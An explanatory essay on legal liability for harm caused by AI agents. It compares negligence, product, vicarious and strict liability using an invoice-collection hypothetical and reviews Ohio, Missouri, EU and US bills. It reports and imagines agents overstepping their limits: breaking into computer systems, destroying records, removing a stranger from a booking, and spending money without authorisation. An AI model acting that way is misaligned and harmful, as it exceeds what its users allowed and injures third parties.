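# Whether strict user liability for the actions of AI agents would improve or worsen safety

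## Who can be held liable when an AI agent causes harm

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, spending money or changing files, with little step-by-step direction. If an agent harms a third party, meaning a person or company that neither uses nor supplies it, the third party can sue for damages under tort law, the part of civil law that covers injuries outside any contract. Courts do not treat an agent as a person who can owe money, so a human being or a company must pay the damages, and lawyers disagree about who that should be. One proposal is strict user liability, under which whoever set the agent to work pays for the harm it does to others, even if that user was not careless.

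A man in Australia wanted a place in a full fitness class and left the matter to his AI agent, which allegedly broke into the booking system and removed another person to make room, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). In the United States, the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told Congress that the creators of AI should be liable for what they build.

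### Users, platforms and developers

Definitions of an agent vary. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) reserve the term for systems that perform computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. The law scholar Maarten Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, includes any AI system that works with minimal human oversight, and some that work with more oversight. The wider definition suits questions of liability better, because an agent can cause harm, such as deleting files, without being as competent as an expert. Under either definition, an agent can act without a person reviewing the action first. For example, it may send an email it has drafted, whereas a chatbot leaves a person to read the draft and decide whether to send it.

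Three parties are involved when an agent acts. The developer trains the model the agent runs on. The platform hosts the agent and offers it to users, whether or not it made the model. The user is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and on whose behalf it acts. Much legal writing has a "deployer" in place of the platform. Srinivasan (2026) describes the usual picture as a developer who builds the system, a deployer who integrates it and a user who directs it. The word "deployer" can mislead because it could mean either a shop that runs an agent for its own business, which is a user, or a company that hosts agents for thousands of shops, which is a platform.

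An AI company that runs an agent on its own model and servers, for its own research, is developer, platform and user at once. The roles can also be divided among more parties, as when a business builds its agent on an open model, which anyone can download, and rents computing power from a cloud provider. Axios notes that this division makes it even harder to say who should pay.

Users also differ in how well they can manage the risk. A company that runs agents all day can assign staff to check them, buy insurance and include the cost of accidents in its prices. A consumer who uses an agent to book a fitness class will do none of this. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that a user's accountability should grow with their ability to make an informed decision, so a doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool while knowing its error rate has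 little ground for passing all the blame to the developer. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, raises the opposite worry, that individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise would carry risks they could not have foreseen.

### The invoice case

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of liability rule matters. A one-person firm tells its agent to recover its unpaid invoices. A platform hosts the agent, which runs on another company's model. To collect the money, the agent breaks into a corporate customer's computer system and destroys records worth $400,000. The firm's owner neither asked for the break-in nor knew about it. The firm has $50,000 in assets, so it is largely judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages a court would award.

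| Rule | What the customer must prove | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The firm, the platform or the developer failed to take reasonable care, and that failure caused the loss | Whichever of them was careless; if none was, the customer bears the loss |
| Product liability | The agent was a product, it was defective, and the defect caused the loss | The developer or the platform |
| Vicarious liability | The agent was working for the firm, and its conduct would have been a tort if an employee had done the same | The firm, up to $50,000 |
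| Strict user liability | The firm's agent caused the loss | The firm, up to $50,000 |
| Strict developer liability | An agent running on the developer's model caused the loss | The developer, in full |

Under negligence, a defendant is liable only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. One test, named after the American judge Learned Hand, finds a defendant careless if the burden of a precaution (B) was smaller than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by its size (L), or B < P × L. The customer's lawyers would therefore look for an easy precaution that the owner skipped. They would have a strong claim if, for example, the owner had switched off a platform setting that makes the agent ask before it logs in to an outside system. If the owner used the agent just as the platform advised, the customer would have to look for carelessness in the platform's monitoring or the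 developer's testing, and those companies hold the evidence. Herbosch counts this imbalance of information among the main obstacles for victims. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposes reducing this obstacle by letting juries infer carelessness solely from a model's clearly flawed behavior, much as they may when a product malfunctions.

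Product liability makes a maker or seller pay for harm caused by a defect in its product. Liability is strict for a manufacturing defect, such as a faulty sensor in one car out of a thousand. For a design defect, it usually depends on whether the maker could reasonably have made the product safer, which is close to a negligence test. Most harmful AI outputs originate in training, so courts tend to class them with design defects. Herbosch proposes treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect to make developers strictly liable for it. Even a design claim can be easier to win than an ordinary negligence claim. Under a California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, once a plaintiff shows that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. But a customer may not get that far, because no state court has clearly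 settled whether software is a product or a service. Some courts also judge defects by what consumers expect, a test that is awkward to apply to a company that never chose the agent.

Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrongs. An employer is liable for a tort that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer hired and supervised with care. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort, so to extend this rule to agents, a court would have to treat the agent as if it were a person and ask whether the same conduct by a human would have been a tort. The answer is clearly yes if the agent broke into a computer and wiped its records. The question is much harder if the agent was merely clumsy. Ramakrishnan finds no sensible standard for calling a general-purpose model "negligent", because there is no population of comparable workers, human or artificial,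 to measure it against. The conduct must also fall within the agent's job. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that goes online to buy party supplies, starts an unrelated conversation with a stranger and defrauds that stranger. Its user would probably not be liable. The firm probably would be liable for the invoice agent, which broke in to get the firm's money. Some scholars would also make developers vicariously liable, though it is a stretch to say that the agent was working for the developer when it pursued money owed to the firm.

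Under strict liability, defendants are liable for harm they caused, however careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger, who must compensate the people injured even after taking reasonable precautions. The customer still has to prove that this agent, working for this firm, did the damage. That may be the hardest part of the case when agents leave poor records, and Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require a way to trace them. How much the customer then recovers depends on whom the legislature makes liable. The customer collects $50,000 and loses $350,000 if the user is liable, but recovers the full amount if the developer is. Under an intermediate rule, residual developer liability, the user pays first and the developer pays whatever the user cannot.

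American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, but that doctrine fits users of AI agents badly. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, requires that the activity create a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage. Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models is clearly not in common usage because it takes so much computing power. By contrast, using an agent for tasks such as chasing invoices is becoming common. Strict user liability would therefore almost certainly need a statute.

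### Care, activity and safety

Here, safety means fewer and smaller harms to third parties. Compensating victims is a separate aim, and a policy can achieve one without the other. A public fund could repay the customer's $400,000 without making future break-ins by agents any less likely. A rule that took the firm's last $50,000 might frighten other small firms into watching their agents, but the customer would recover only an eighth of its loss. Ramakrishnan believes that justice between the two parties is at the core of tort law, but concentrates on preventing harm, partly because the worst risks from AI are so large that prevention plausibly matters more than fairness between litigants. A reader who cares more about fairness could accept every finding about safety and still prefer a different rule.

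Liability can reduce harm by raising the care level, which is how carefully people do something, or by lowering the activity level, which is how much of it they do. A user takes care by giving an agent narrow permissions and reading its plan before it acts. The user sets the activity level by deciding how many tasks to give the agent, and whether to let an agent collect debts at all.

Ramakrishnan explains the difference with a truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles put pedestrians at extra risk, but few judges would let a jury find the driver negligent for choosing the scenic road. A driver who drives well therefore pays nothing for that risk and has no financial reason to consider it. Under strict liability, the driver would pay for any accident on the extra miles, and so would take the long route only when the view was worth the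 added danger to others. The same reasoning applies to the firm. Under negligence, once the owner takes every precaution a court would consider reasonable, the small remaining risk costs the firm nothing, whether the agent runs once or ten thousand times. Under strict liability, each run has an expected cost, so the owner has a reason to write the reminder letters by hand when the agent adds little. The owner also still has a reason to take care, because careful users cause fewer losses and so pay less often. Strict liability therefore affects both how much the owner uses the agent and how carefully, while negligence mainly affects care. Under either rule, a firm with $50,000 has a financial incentive to avoid losses only up to that amount.

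Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether negligence law can deal with AI failures that no known precaution would prevent. By Ramakrishnan's account, Weil argues that it cannot, because a court could not point to a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the activity itself careless. In a 1951 English case about a stray cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that if a ground cannot host cricket without substantial risk, nobody should play there. Pennsylvania's highest court has said that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to use. On this view, releasing a dangerous model can be negligent no matter how well the developer tested it.

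The reply is persuasive for developers, but I think it is weaker for users. Ramakrishnan explains the driving example by noting that courts defer to ordinary social habits, and people accept driving despite its risks. Handing chores to an agent is becoming a similar habit, which suggests courts might defer to it too.

A judge who would not let a jury find someone negligent just for choosing to take a scenic drive is unlikely to let a jury find someone negligent just for choosing to use an AI agent for invoices.

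### The law in December 2026

Negligence is the default in the United States. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, California law makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care or skill in managing their property or person. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that judges who regard AI as useful to society will probably not hold its makers strictly liable under current law. Bills now before Congress would change this, mostly to developers' disadvantage.

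California has also barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The statute, AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system. The word "used" covers the owner of the firm, who could not answer the customer by saying that the agent broke in on its own initiative. The owner could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in, that something else destroyed the records, or that the developer deserves more of the blame. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, a commentary from the law firm Jones Walker, call the statute narrow and point out that it does not create strict liability. The customer must still prove that someone was careless. The barred defence may have been weak even before the statute. Lee and colleagues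 also describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal rejected an airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements.

The European Union has gone further on products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, a date corrected by the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. According to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a guide from an association of privacy professionals, the directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software supplied noncommercially. Victims have to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.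 Online platforms can also be liable for defective products sold through them if they act like other sellers, according to a European Parliament summary.

The customer in the invoice case could not claim under the directive, because only natural persons can and the customer is a company. The directive also doesn't make users liable. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It included a presumption of causality. Herbosch explains that once the victim had shown both fault and harm, the court would assume that the fault caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so whether a European user is liable for an agent's break-in depends on the national law of each member state.

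### Crimes without a culprit

According to Stanciuc, Weil told Bloomberg in October 2026 that existing law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted. One difficulty is that the main American hacking statute requires proof of intent. The owner of the firm did not intend a break-in, the developer had never heard of the customer, and a court would struggle to find legally relevant intent in the agent.

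Civil law has a similar gap, which Ramakrishnan calls the remedial black-hole problem. Negligence law protects people broadly against bodily injury and property damage, but it covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, such as when the parties have a contract or some other special relationship. The main protection against fraud is the tort of deceit, which requires a person who meant to deceive. If a human debt collector sent a customer a forged court order demanding payment, and the customer cancelled a profitable contract to find the cash, the collector would be liable for deceit. If the agent had done this instead of touching the customer's system, no human would have meant to deceive, and even a careless developer could argue that it had no duty to protect the customer from financial loss. In the original case, the customer has a stronger claim if the court treats the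 destroyed records as damaged property, but it still recovers nothing under negligence if everyone took reasonable care.

Some lawyers think courts can extend existing doctrine to cover harm caused by AI agents. Lee and colleagues describe a Stanford white paper in which Daniel Gervais and John Nay observe that courts already attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds, and could attribute an agent's conduct to the people and companies behind it. Gervais and Nay suggest factors for deciding when to do so, including how far the agent departed from its instructions and how persistently it worked around obstacles to its goal. These factors are not yet a recognised legal test.

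Most proposals for closing the gap target developers. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies liable for what their systems do. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) also finds gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Ramakrishnan would have courts recognise that developers have a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it. Strict user liability would instead close the gap by making the firm that uses the agent liable. The customer would need to show only that the firm's agent caused the loss, as long as the statute covered lost money as well as damaged property.

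## The case for strict liability on users

Supporters of user liability point to the decisions the user makes. In the invoice case, the owner of the firm chose to have software chase the debts, gave the agent its access and let it run unattended. The developer had never heard of the customer whose records the agent destroyed, and the customer had no say in the owner's decisions.

### Control over the agent

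Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, a post for a company that trains staff in AI compliance, writes that a business running an agent controls which tasks the agent gets, which systems and passwords it can reach, who approves that access and who monitors it. In one example, a sales team lets an agent edit its customer database and tells it to combine duplicate entries. The agent wrongly combines two separate entries, erasing a customer's history. Hennis holds the developer responsible for the merge logic, if that was faulty, and the team responsible for granting access with no review step and giving an untested instruction. A developer that sells one model to thousands of businesses sets none of those permissions. Making users bear the loss gives the businesses that do set them a reason to restrict what an agent can access.

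Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, made a similar argument at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. He argued that people do not treat a tool as the problem when it has only carried out its user's instructions. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct." Ferguson added that AI companies had often announced that their agents had escaped control when logs of the agents' instructions and actions showed that they were following orders.

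These remarks support user liability less than they seem to. Ferguson was asked about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. In many such incidents the developer was also the user, so blaming whoever held the hammer does not distinguish between the two. Hennis notes that Reuters took the remarks to be about developers. Ferguson also did not call for a new liability statute. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, the FTC chair first wants to find out whether existing product liability and consumer protection laws are enough, and the agency has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety evaluator METR.

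A hammer lands where its owner swings it, but an AI agent can choose how to carry out a task. The owner of the invoice firm asked for payment, and the agent chose burglary as the means. To justify holding the owner liable for the burglary, supporters of strict liability must also argue that whoever delegates a task is responsible for the methods as well as the goal.

Many people in the technology industry hold the broader view that the law should govern how people use AI and leave its development alone. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued this in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models. Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and thought lawmakers should regulate the bomb. The FTC acted on a similar view when it set aside its 2024 order penalising Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that could produce fake consumer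 reviews. Ferguson had dissented from the order as a commissioner, and the agency set it aside after Ferguson became chair. As Holland & Knight (2026) explain, the FTC concluded that its original complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive material itself, that the product was inherently deceptive, or that the company had reason to know its users would break the law.

Rytr is an easy case for this view because anyone who orders a fake review wants one. An AI agent, however, may take a harmful step that neither the user nor the developer wanted. Governing use also does not require strict liability, since a negligence rule for users would do so too. Supporters of strict liability therefore need other arguments, the oldest of which comes from employment.

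### The employer analogy

*AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) proposes extending the vicarious liability of employers, known as *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), to AI. In agency law, an agent acts for another person, the principal. An AI system owns nothing and cannot pay damages, so a victim can recover only from the human principal behind it. Lior argues that the principal is also best placed to take precautions, buy insurance and keep the system's activity at the right level, while victims can do little to protect themselves. Lior borrows the law professor Jack Balkin's example of the golem, a clay figure in Jewish legend. The rabbi who brings it to life is liable for the damage it does.

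Other scholars have compared AI systems to products, animals and "electronic persons". Lior thinks all these comparisons reduce to agency, because in each one a human who controls the system ultimately pays for the harm it causes. Matthew Scherer had also drawn on agency law for autonomous systems in the 2018 article *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*.

The analogy also supports an argument about fairness. If the agent had collected the money lawfully, the firm would have kept it all. A firm that keeps the gains from a persistent agent while strangers bear the losses will keep running the agent even when the losses exceed the gains. Lior cites the political theorist Harold Laski, who wrote in 1916 that a blameless master pays for a servant's torts because placing the loss on the master disturbs society least.

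The comparison has weak points. An employer interviews, trains and can dismiss an employee, whereas the owner of a one-person firm rents an agent that another company trained. Employers are also usually richer than their employees, so *respondeat superior* shifts liability to someone who can pay. Strict user liability could instead put it on a firm with $50,000 when the developer has billions.

The analogy also doesn't settle who the principal is, so someone could accept it and still hold the platform liable. Lior allows that the definition of the principal may vary, as long as whoever controls the system is liable, and discusses cases with several principals. The article also cites Balkin's view that the duty falls on the company that "manufactures, installs, sells, and operates the robot".

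### Why the rule should be strict

Strict liability, unlike negligence, gives even a careful user a financial reason to use agents less. Suppose each reminder an agent sends saves the user $2 worth of time and carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing someone else a $400,000 loss, which is an expected harm of $4. Under negligence, a careful user would send them all, at a net cost to society of $2 each. Under strict liability, a user who could pay the full damages would write the reminders by hand instead.

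Strict liability on the developer would also discourage use, because the developer would raise its prices. But a developer that charges every customer the same rate makes harmless tasks, such as drafting a birthday message, more expensive along with risky ones, such as debt collection. The user knows what the task is, what it is worth and whether a person could do it instead. This is the best reason to hold the user liable rather than the developer, although a platform that can see its customers' tasks could also charge more for the risky ones. The argument depends on users having enough money to pay the damages. An owner with only $50,000 to lose faces an expected cost of 50 cents per reminder, less than the $2 each one saves, and so keeps sending them.

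Strict liability may also produce better information about risks. A commenter on the forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* points out that negligence rules can discourage companies from looking for risks in their own models, because a company that finds a danger and releases the model anyway creates evidence against itself. Similarly, a firm that records its agent's near misses gives a future plaintiff proof that it knew of the risk. If the firm owes the same damages whether or not it knew, the record cannot hurt it in a claim for compensation, and might help it prevent the next accident.

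Not every advocate of no-fault liability supports user liability. The post, for example, would make whoever deploys a model responsible for what the model does. OpenAI would be responsible for agents that it runs. Google would be responsible for another company's model if Google ran it, but not if the other company ran it on Google's hardware. A private individual would be responsible only for a model they ran themselves, on a home computer or in the cloud. The owner of the invoice firm, who uses a platform's agent, would not be liable.

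### A defendant the victim can name

The customer in the invoice case knows who was demanding money, but not which model the agent ran on, how the developer tested that model or what the platform's monitoring recorded. Under strict user liability, the customer would only have to prove that the firm's agent caused the damage.

Strict liability would matter most for small losses. If the agent had done $5,000 of damage, hiring an expert to examine the model's training would cost the customer more than the claim was worth. Under a negligence rule, many such harms would go uncompensated, and nobody would have a financial reason to prevent them. Strict liability makes some of these claims cheap enough to bring.

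Supporters can add that the user need not bear the final loss. After paying the customer, the firm could seek repayment from the platform or the developer if the agent was defective. The firm is better equipped for that dispute than an outsider because it has a contract with the platform and can read its agent's logs. However, that contract may block or reduce repayment, since software companies' standard terms commonly limit what they owe customers.

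### Paying for safer agents

Strict user liability might also lead developers to build safer agents. Suppose one agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $400,000 loss to a stranger, and a rival agent has a 1 in 4,000 chance. A user who must pay for every loss, and can afford to, expects to pay $400 a year with the riskier agent and $100 with the safer one. The user should be willing to pay up to $300 a year more for the safer agent, which gives developers a reason to build it. Under a negligence rule, a careful user would expect to owe nothing with either agent, unless a court treated choosing the riskier one as careless in itself.

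Few small firms could estimate these probabilities, but an insurer that covers thousands of users could do so by counting which agents lead to claims. It could then charge a higher premium for riskier agents, and the owner could use the premiums to compare the agents' safety without understanding the technology.

Economic theory supports this argument for users who know the risks and can pay damages in full. But the invoice firm can lose no more than $50,000, so its expected cost is $50 a year with the riskier agent and $12.50 with the safer one, which makes the safer agent worth only $37.50 a year more to the firm.

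### The Ohio bill

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, comes closest to putting these arguments into law. Most of the bill would deny AI systems legal personhood and bar them from marrying, owning property or managing a company. One clause makes "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for any direct or indirect harm that the system causes, "whether used as intended or misused". Developers and manufacturers may be liable if a defect in the system's design, construction or instructions causes the harm. A user's misuse does not make developers or manufacturers liable without proof of negligence or a design defect.

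Claggett wants to stop people from avoiding responsibility in court by blaming machines. In Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, Claggett says developers would get some protection because, if a company's software is correct, "we're not gonna blame them for somebody misusing their software."

Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, the legislature's official summary, reads the bill as holding users liable for the harm their AI systems cause. But the bill never uses the word "strict" or any phrase such as "regardless of fault". A separate clause requires owners to properly oversee systems that could affect people's welfare, property or safety, and states that inadequate supervision "may constitute negligence or another applicable basis of liability". That clause would be largely unnecessary if owners already had to pay for every harm, and courts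 usually avoid interpretations that make part of a statute pointless.

The firm's lawyer would therefore argue, reasonably, that "responsibility" only identifies whom to sue, and that the customer must still prove carelessness. The customer's lawyer would reply, also reasonably, that the bill covers systems "used as intended", and someone who uses a system as intended has usually done nothing careless.

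It is also unclear who would pay. The bill defines an "owner" as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" an AI system, which seems to include both developers and platforms. If the words "who directed or employed the AI" describe only the user, all owners are responsible for every harm, and the bill imposes broad liability on AI companies. But if the words also describe owners, a developer that merely built the system is not responsible as an owner. The second reading is more plausible, because there would be little reason to limit developers' liability to defects and negligence if they were already responsible as owners. Still, the Ohio Capital Journal reports that responsibility falls on "the user or the developer".

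On the narrower reading, the user might be the only person a victim could sue. Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, told the Ohio Capital Journal that product liability law generally does not cover software, because software is not tangible property. If so, a clause that makes developers liable "consistent with principles of product liability" would apply to few of them unless lawmakers amended it. Scott also warned that the bill's definition of AI is broad enough to include spellcheck and GPS navigation. Under strict liability, that definition would make drivers pay for harm caused by bad directions, even if they had followed them sensibly.

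Another clause would limit what victims could collect. A victim could not collect damages owed by a company from its parent company or a "key stakeholder" without proving one of a few abuses, such as deliberately underfunding the company to avoid paying damages. If the invoice firm were a limited liability company, its owner's house and savings would probably be safe. In the forum discussion of no-fault liability, where the proposal extended to criminal law, one commenter expected individuals to respond by creating a company solely to run their AI.

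TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI companies, called the bill's liability provisions "an existential risk" for developers. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill for closing a loophole that would let a corporation deploy an AI system and then deny responsibility for the harm. That aim is narrower than making every consumer liable. Claggett promised amendments after the criticism. The Ohio Legislature lists three committee hearings in October and November 2025, and the Ohio House still listed the bill as in committee in April 2026. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the two-year session ends on 31 December 2026.

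### The Missouri bills

Missouri lawmakers considered very similar language in 2026. The Missouri Senate's *Senate Bill No. 1474*, from Senator Joe Nicola, has the same harm clause and definition of "owner" as the Ohio bill. A committee in the Missouri House of Representatives merged two bills and replaced "owner" with "deployer". But the resulting *House Committee Substitute for House Bill Nos. 1746 & 1769* still defines a deployer as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" an AI system, so the change did not clarify whether developers were included.

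The committee also added a definition of "end-user" as someone who relies on an AI system for particular tasks but "does not have control over" it. The term never appears again. Responsibility for harm falls on the "deployer or user", and a court would have to guess whether that includes end-users. The gap is awkward because control is the main justification for holding users liable, and the committee had recognised that some users have none.

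Under another sentence in the substitute, wrongdoing by the developer shall not "impute liability to the developer". Taken literally, this means that a developer's own wrongdoing would not make it liable. The committee presumably meant to write "deployer" in the quoted phrase. With that correction, the invoice firm would not have to pay for the developer's mistakes, which is the opposite of strict user liability.

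Developers and deployers could show that they had exercised proper oversight by following standards based on the AI risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Those who followed the standards but were still negligent would not face criminal liability or punitive damages. The invoice firm could use this protection to resist a claim of poor supervision. The customer would then recover from the firm only if liability was strict, so the protection made it more important to decide whether it was, which the committee did not do.

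Little of this seems to have come up in the hearing. The Missouri House of Representatives' official summary, *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*, reports that the committee approved the substitute 10 to 0 and that nobody spoke in person against the bill as introduced. Supporters talked about keeping people from treating AI as human and about how fast the technology was advancing.

In May, Bos (2026) testified against a third version, SB 1012, on behalf of NetChoice, a technology trade association (*Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*). By Bos's account, the bill would treat anyone who substantially modified an AI system as a developer, treat AI systems as products under product liability law, and bar contracts from limiting liability. Bos objected that companies would owe unlimited damages for harms they could not foresee or control, whereas tort law ordinarily protects people who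 take due care.

The objection was to liability for AI companies, but it applies more strongly to users. If a developer cannot foresee what its own system will do, the owner of a one-person firm certainly cannot. Bos also complained that companies would get no credit for investing in safety, because calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would be no defence. This point is weaker because, under strict liability, a company that makes its agents safer causes fewer accidents and pays fewer claims, so it gains from the investment even without a defence.

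Nicola had defended the idea at a Senate hearing some months before. "Liability cannot be avoided by blaming autonomy, complexity or black box algorithms," the senator said, according to Government Technology's *Missouri Lawmakers Consider Limits to AI Identity, Deepfakes*. This explains why some human or company should pay, but it does not answer Bos's later objection about paying for harm that reasonable care would not have prevented.

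None of these bills became law. Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026), a legislative tracker, reports that the only AI measure to pass in the 2026 session was a ban on advertising AI systems as able to provide therapy. It attributes the failure of the broader bills to pressure from the Trump administration, which wanted states to defer to federal policy, and to fears of losing nearly $900 million in federal rural broadband funding.

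### The European operator proposal

The European Parliament produced a much more careful design in October 2020, when it asked the European Commission to propose a regulation on civil liability for AI and attached a draft. The draft made "operators" of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, even if they had been diligent or the system had acted autonomously. It exempted them only for harm caused by events outside anyone's control, such as natural disasters.

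A "frontend operator" was a person or company that had some control over the risk of running the system and benefited from its operation, so the definition combined the arguments from control and from benefit. The invoice firm would probably have qualified. Someone who used a system without that degree of control would not have been liable under the draft. A "backend operator" was a company that continuously defined the system's features and supplied data and essential support, as many platforms and some developers do. A victim could claim the full amount from any operator, and the operators would then divide the cost according to how much control each had.

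The draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for damage to property or for serious non-physical harm that caused a provable financial loss. Frontend operators of high-risk systems would have had to carry insurance to cover those amounts. The caps would have limited what victims could recover, but the insurance would have made them much surer of being paid. The customer's $400,000 loss would have fallen within the €1 million cap, and an insurer would have paid what the firm could not.

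That outcome depended on the agent being on a list of high-risk systems, and software for chasing invoices seems unlikely to be on it. Under the draft, operators of other systems were presumed to be at fault unless they proved otherwise, for example by showing that they had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed the updates. A careful firm would therefore have owed the customer nothing. The Commission did not adopt the strict rule even for high-risk systems, and its own 2022 proposal, since withdrawn, kept liability tied to fault.

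## The case for liability on developers or platforms

The European draft would have made the company behind a high-risk system liable alongside the business that ran it. Most American proposals place liability first on the developer, and one would exempt users altogether. Supporters of these proposals care more about who could prevent future harm than about whose task the agent was carrying out.

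### One repair for every user

A firm that uses an AI agent to chase unpaid invoices can refuse to give it a password or insist on approving each login. These precautions would not change what the model does when a debtor ignores its emails, nor would they protect other firms' debtors. The developer can change every agent that runs on the model by retraining it once. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from AI, argues that the developers of the most advanced models have exclusive control over the training data, design, testing and safety mechanisms that determine whether a model does harm. This is close to true of models that customers can reach only over the internet, but it is an overstatement for open models, which users can retrain.

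Developers can also see more failures than any one user can. Suppose an agent breaks into a debtor's system once in every 10,000 collection jobs. A firm that runs 200 jobs a year would expect one break-in every fifty years, so the agent would almost certainly look safe from the firm's own records. A developer whose model handles a million such jobs a month could find about a hundred break-ins a month if it checked for them.

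Stephen Pearson argues in *Whodunit?*, a 2026 comment in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, that developers can prevent harm more precisely than users can. Users who fear being sued but cannot tell which instructions are dangerous have to avoid any that might conceivably go wrong. Developers know more about which requests lead to trouble and can block only those. Either approach might prevent the same break-in, but the users' caution would also sacrifice a great deal of harmless work. Pearson therefore calls developers the least-cost avoiders, the legal term for those who can prevent an accident at the lowest cost.

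Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes how Operator, an early OpenAI agent, reportedly spent a person's money without authorisation. It warns that the same failed safeguard might have allowed much larger purchases. The customer could cancel a card or stop using Operator, but only OpenAI could repair the safeguard.

A large company can also spread losses across its customers. In a 1944 California case about an exploding soda bottle, Justice Roger Traynor wrote that a manufacturer could insure against the risk of injury and distribute it "among the public as a cost of doing business". *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies that reasoning to most companies that train and deploy AI. The customer's $400,000 loss, spread over a million subscribers, comes to 40 cents each. Spreading losses doesn't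 by itself prevent them, but a developer that pays for a hundred break-ins a month has a strong reason to find out why they happen.

According to the Future of Life Institute, developers routinely use contracts to disclaim responsibility and pass it to smaller companies, which have little ability to test or fix the model.

### What the bills would require

Treasury Secretary Bessent wants AI's creators to be liable, but he prefers existing liability law to new rules. Stanciuc reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, agrees. Existing law mostly requires proof of carelessness, so their position would add little to the rights the customer in the invoice case already has. Several members of Congress want to go further.

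The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems nationwide. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), a statement from Hawley's office, the senator compares AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can sue the manufacturer. Bexis (2025), a critic of the bill who writes on a product liability blog, lists four grounds for suing a developer: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Even the strict liability claim requires a defect, so the customer could not win merely by proving that the agent wiped the customer's records. The headings of the liability sections in the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* refer to harm "to business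 or consumer", which suggests that a company could sue for harm it suffered. It could not do so under the European directive.

Deployers would face much less liability than developers under this bill. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer could be liable for substantially modifying a system without the developer's permission or for intentionally misusing it. Otherwise, the deployer could ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer was available, solvent and within the court's jurisdiction. The deployer is thus a backup for a developer that cannot pay, which is the reverse of residual developer liability. The bill would also void terms in user agreements that unreasonably restrict the developer's liability.

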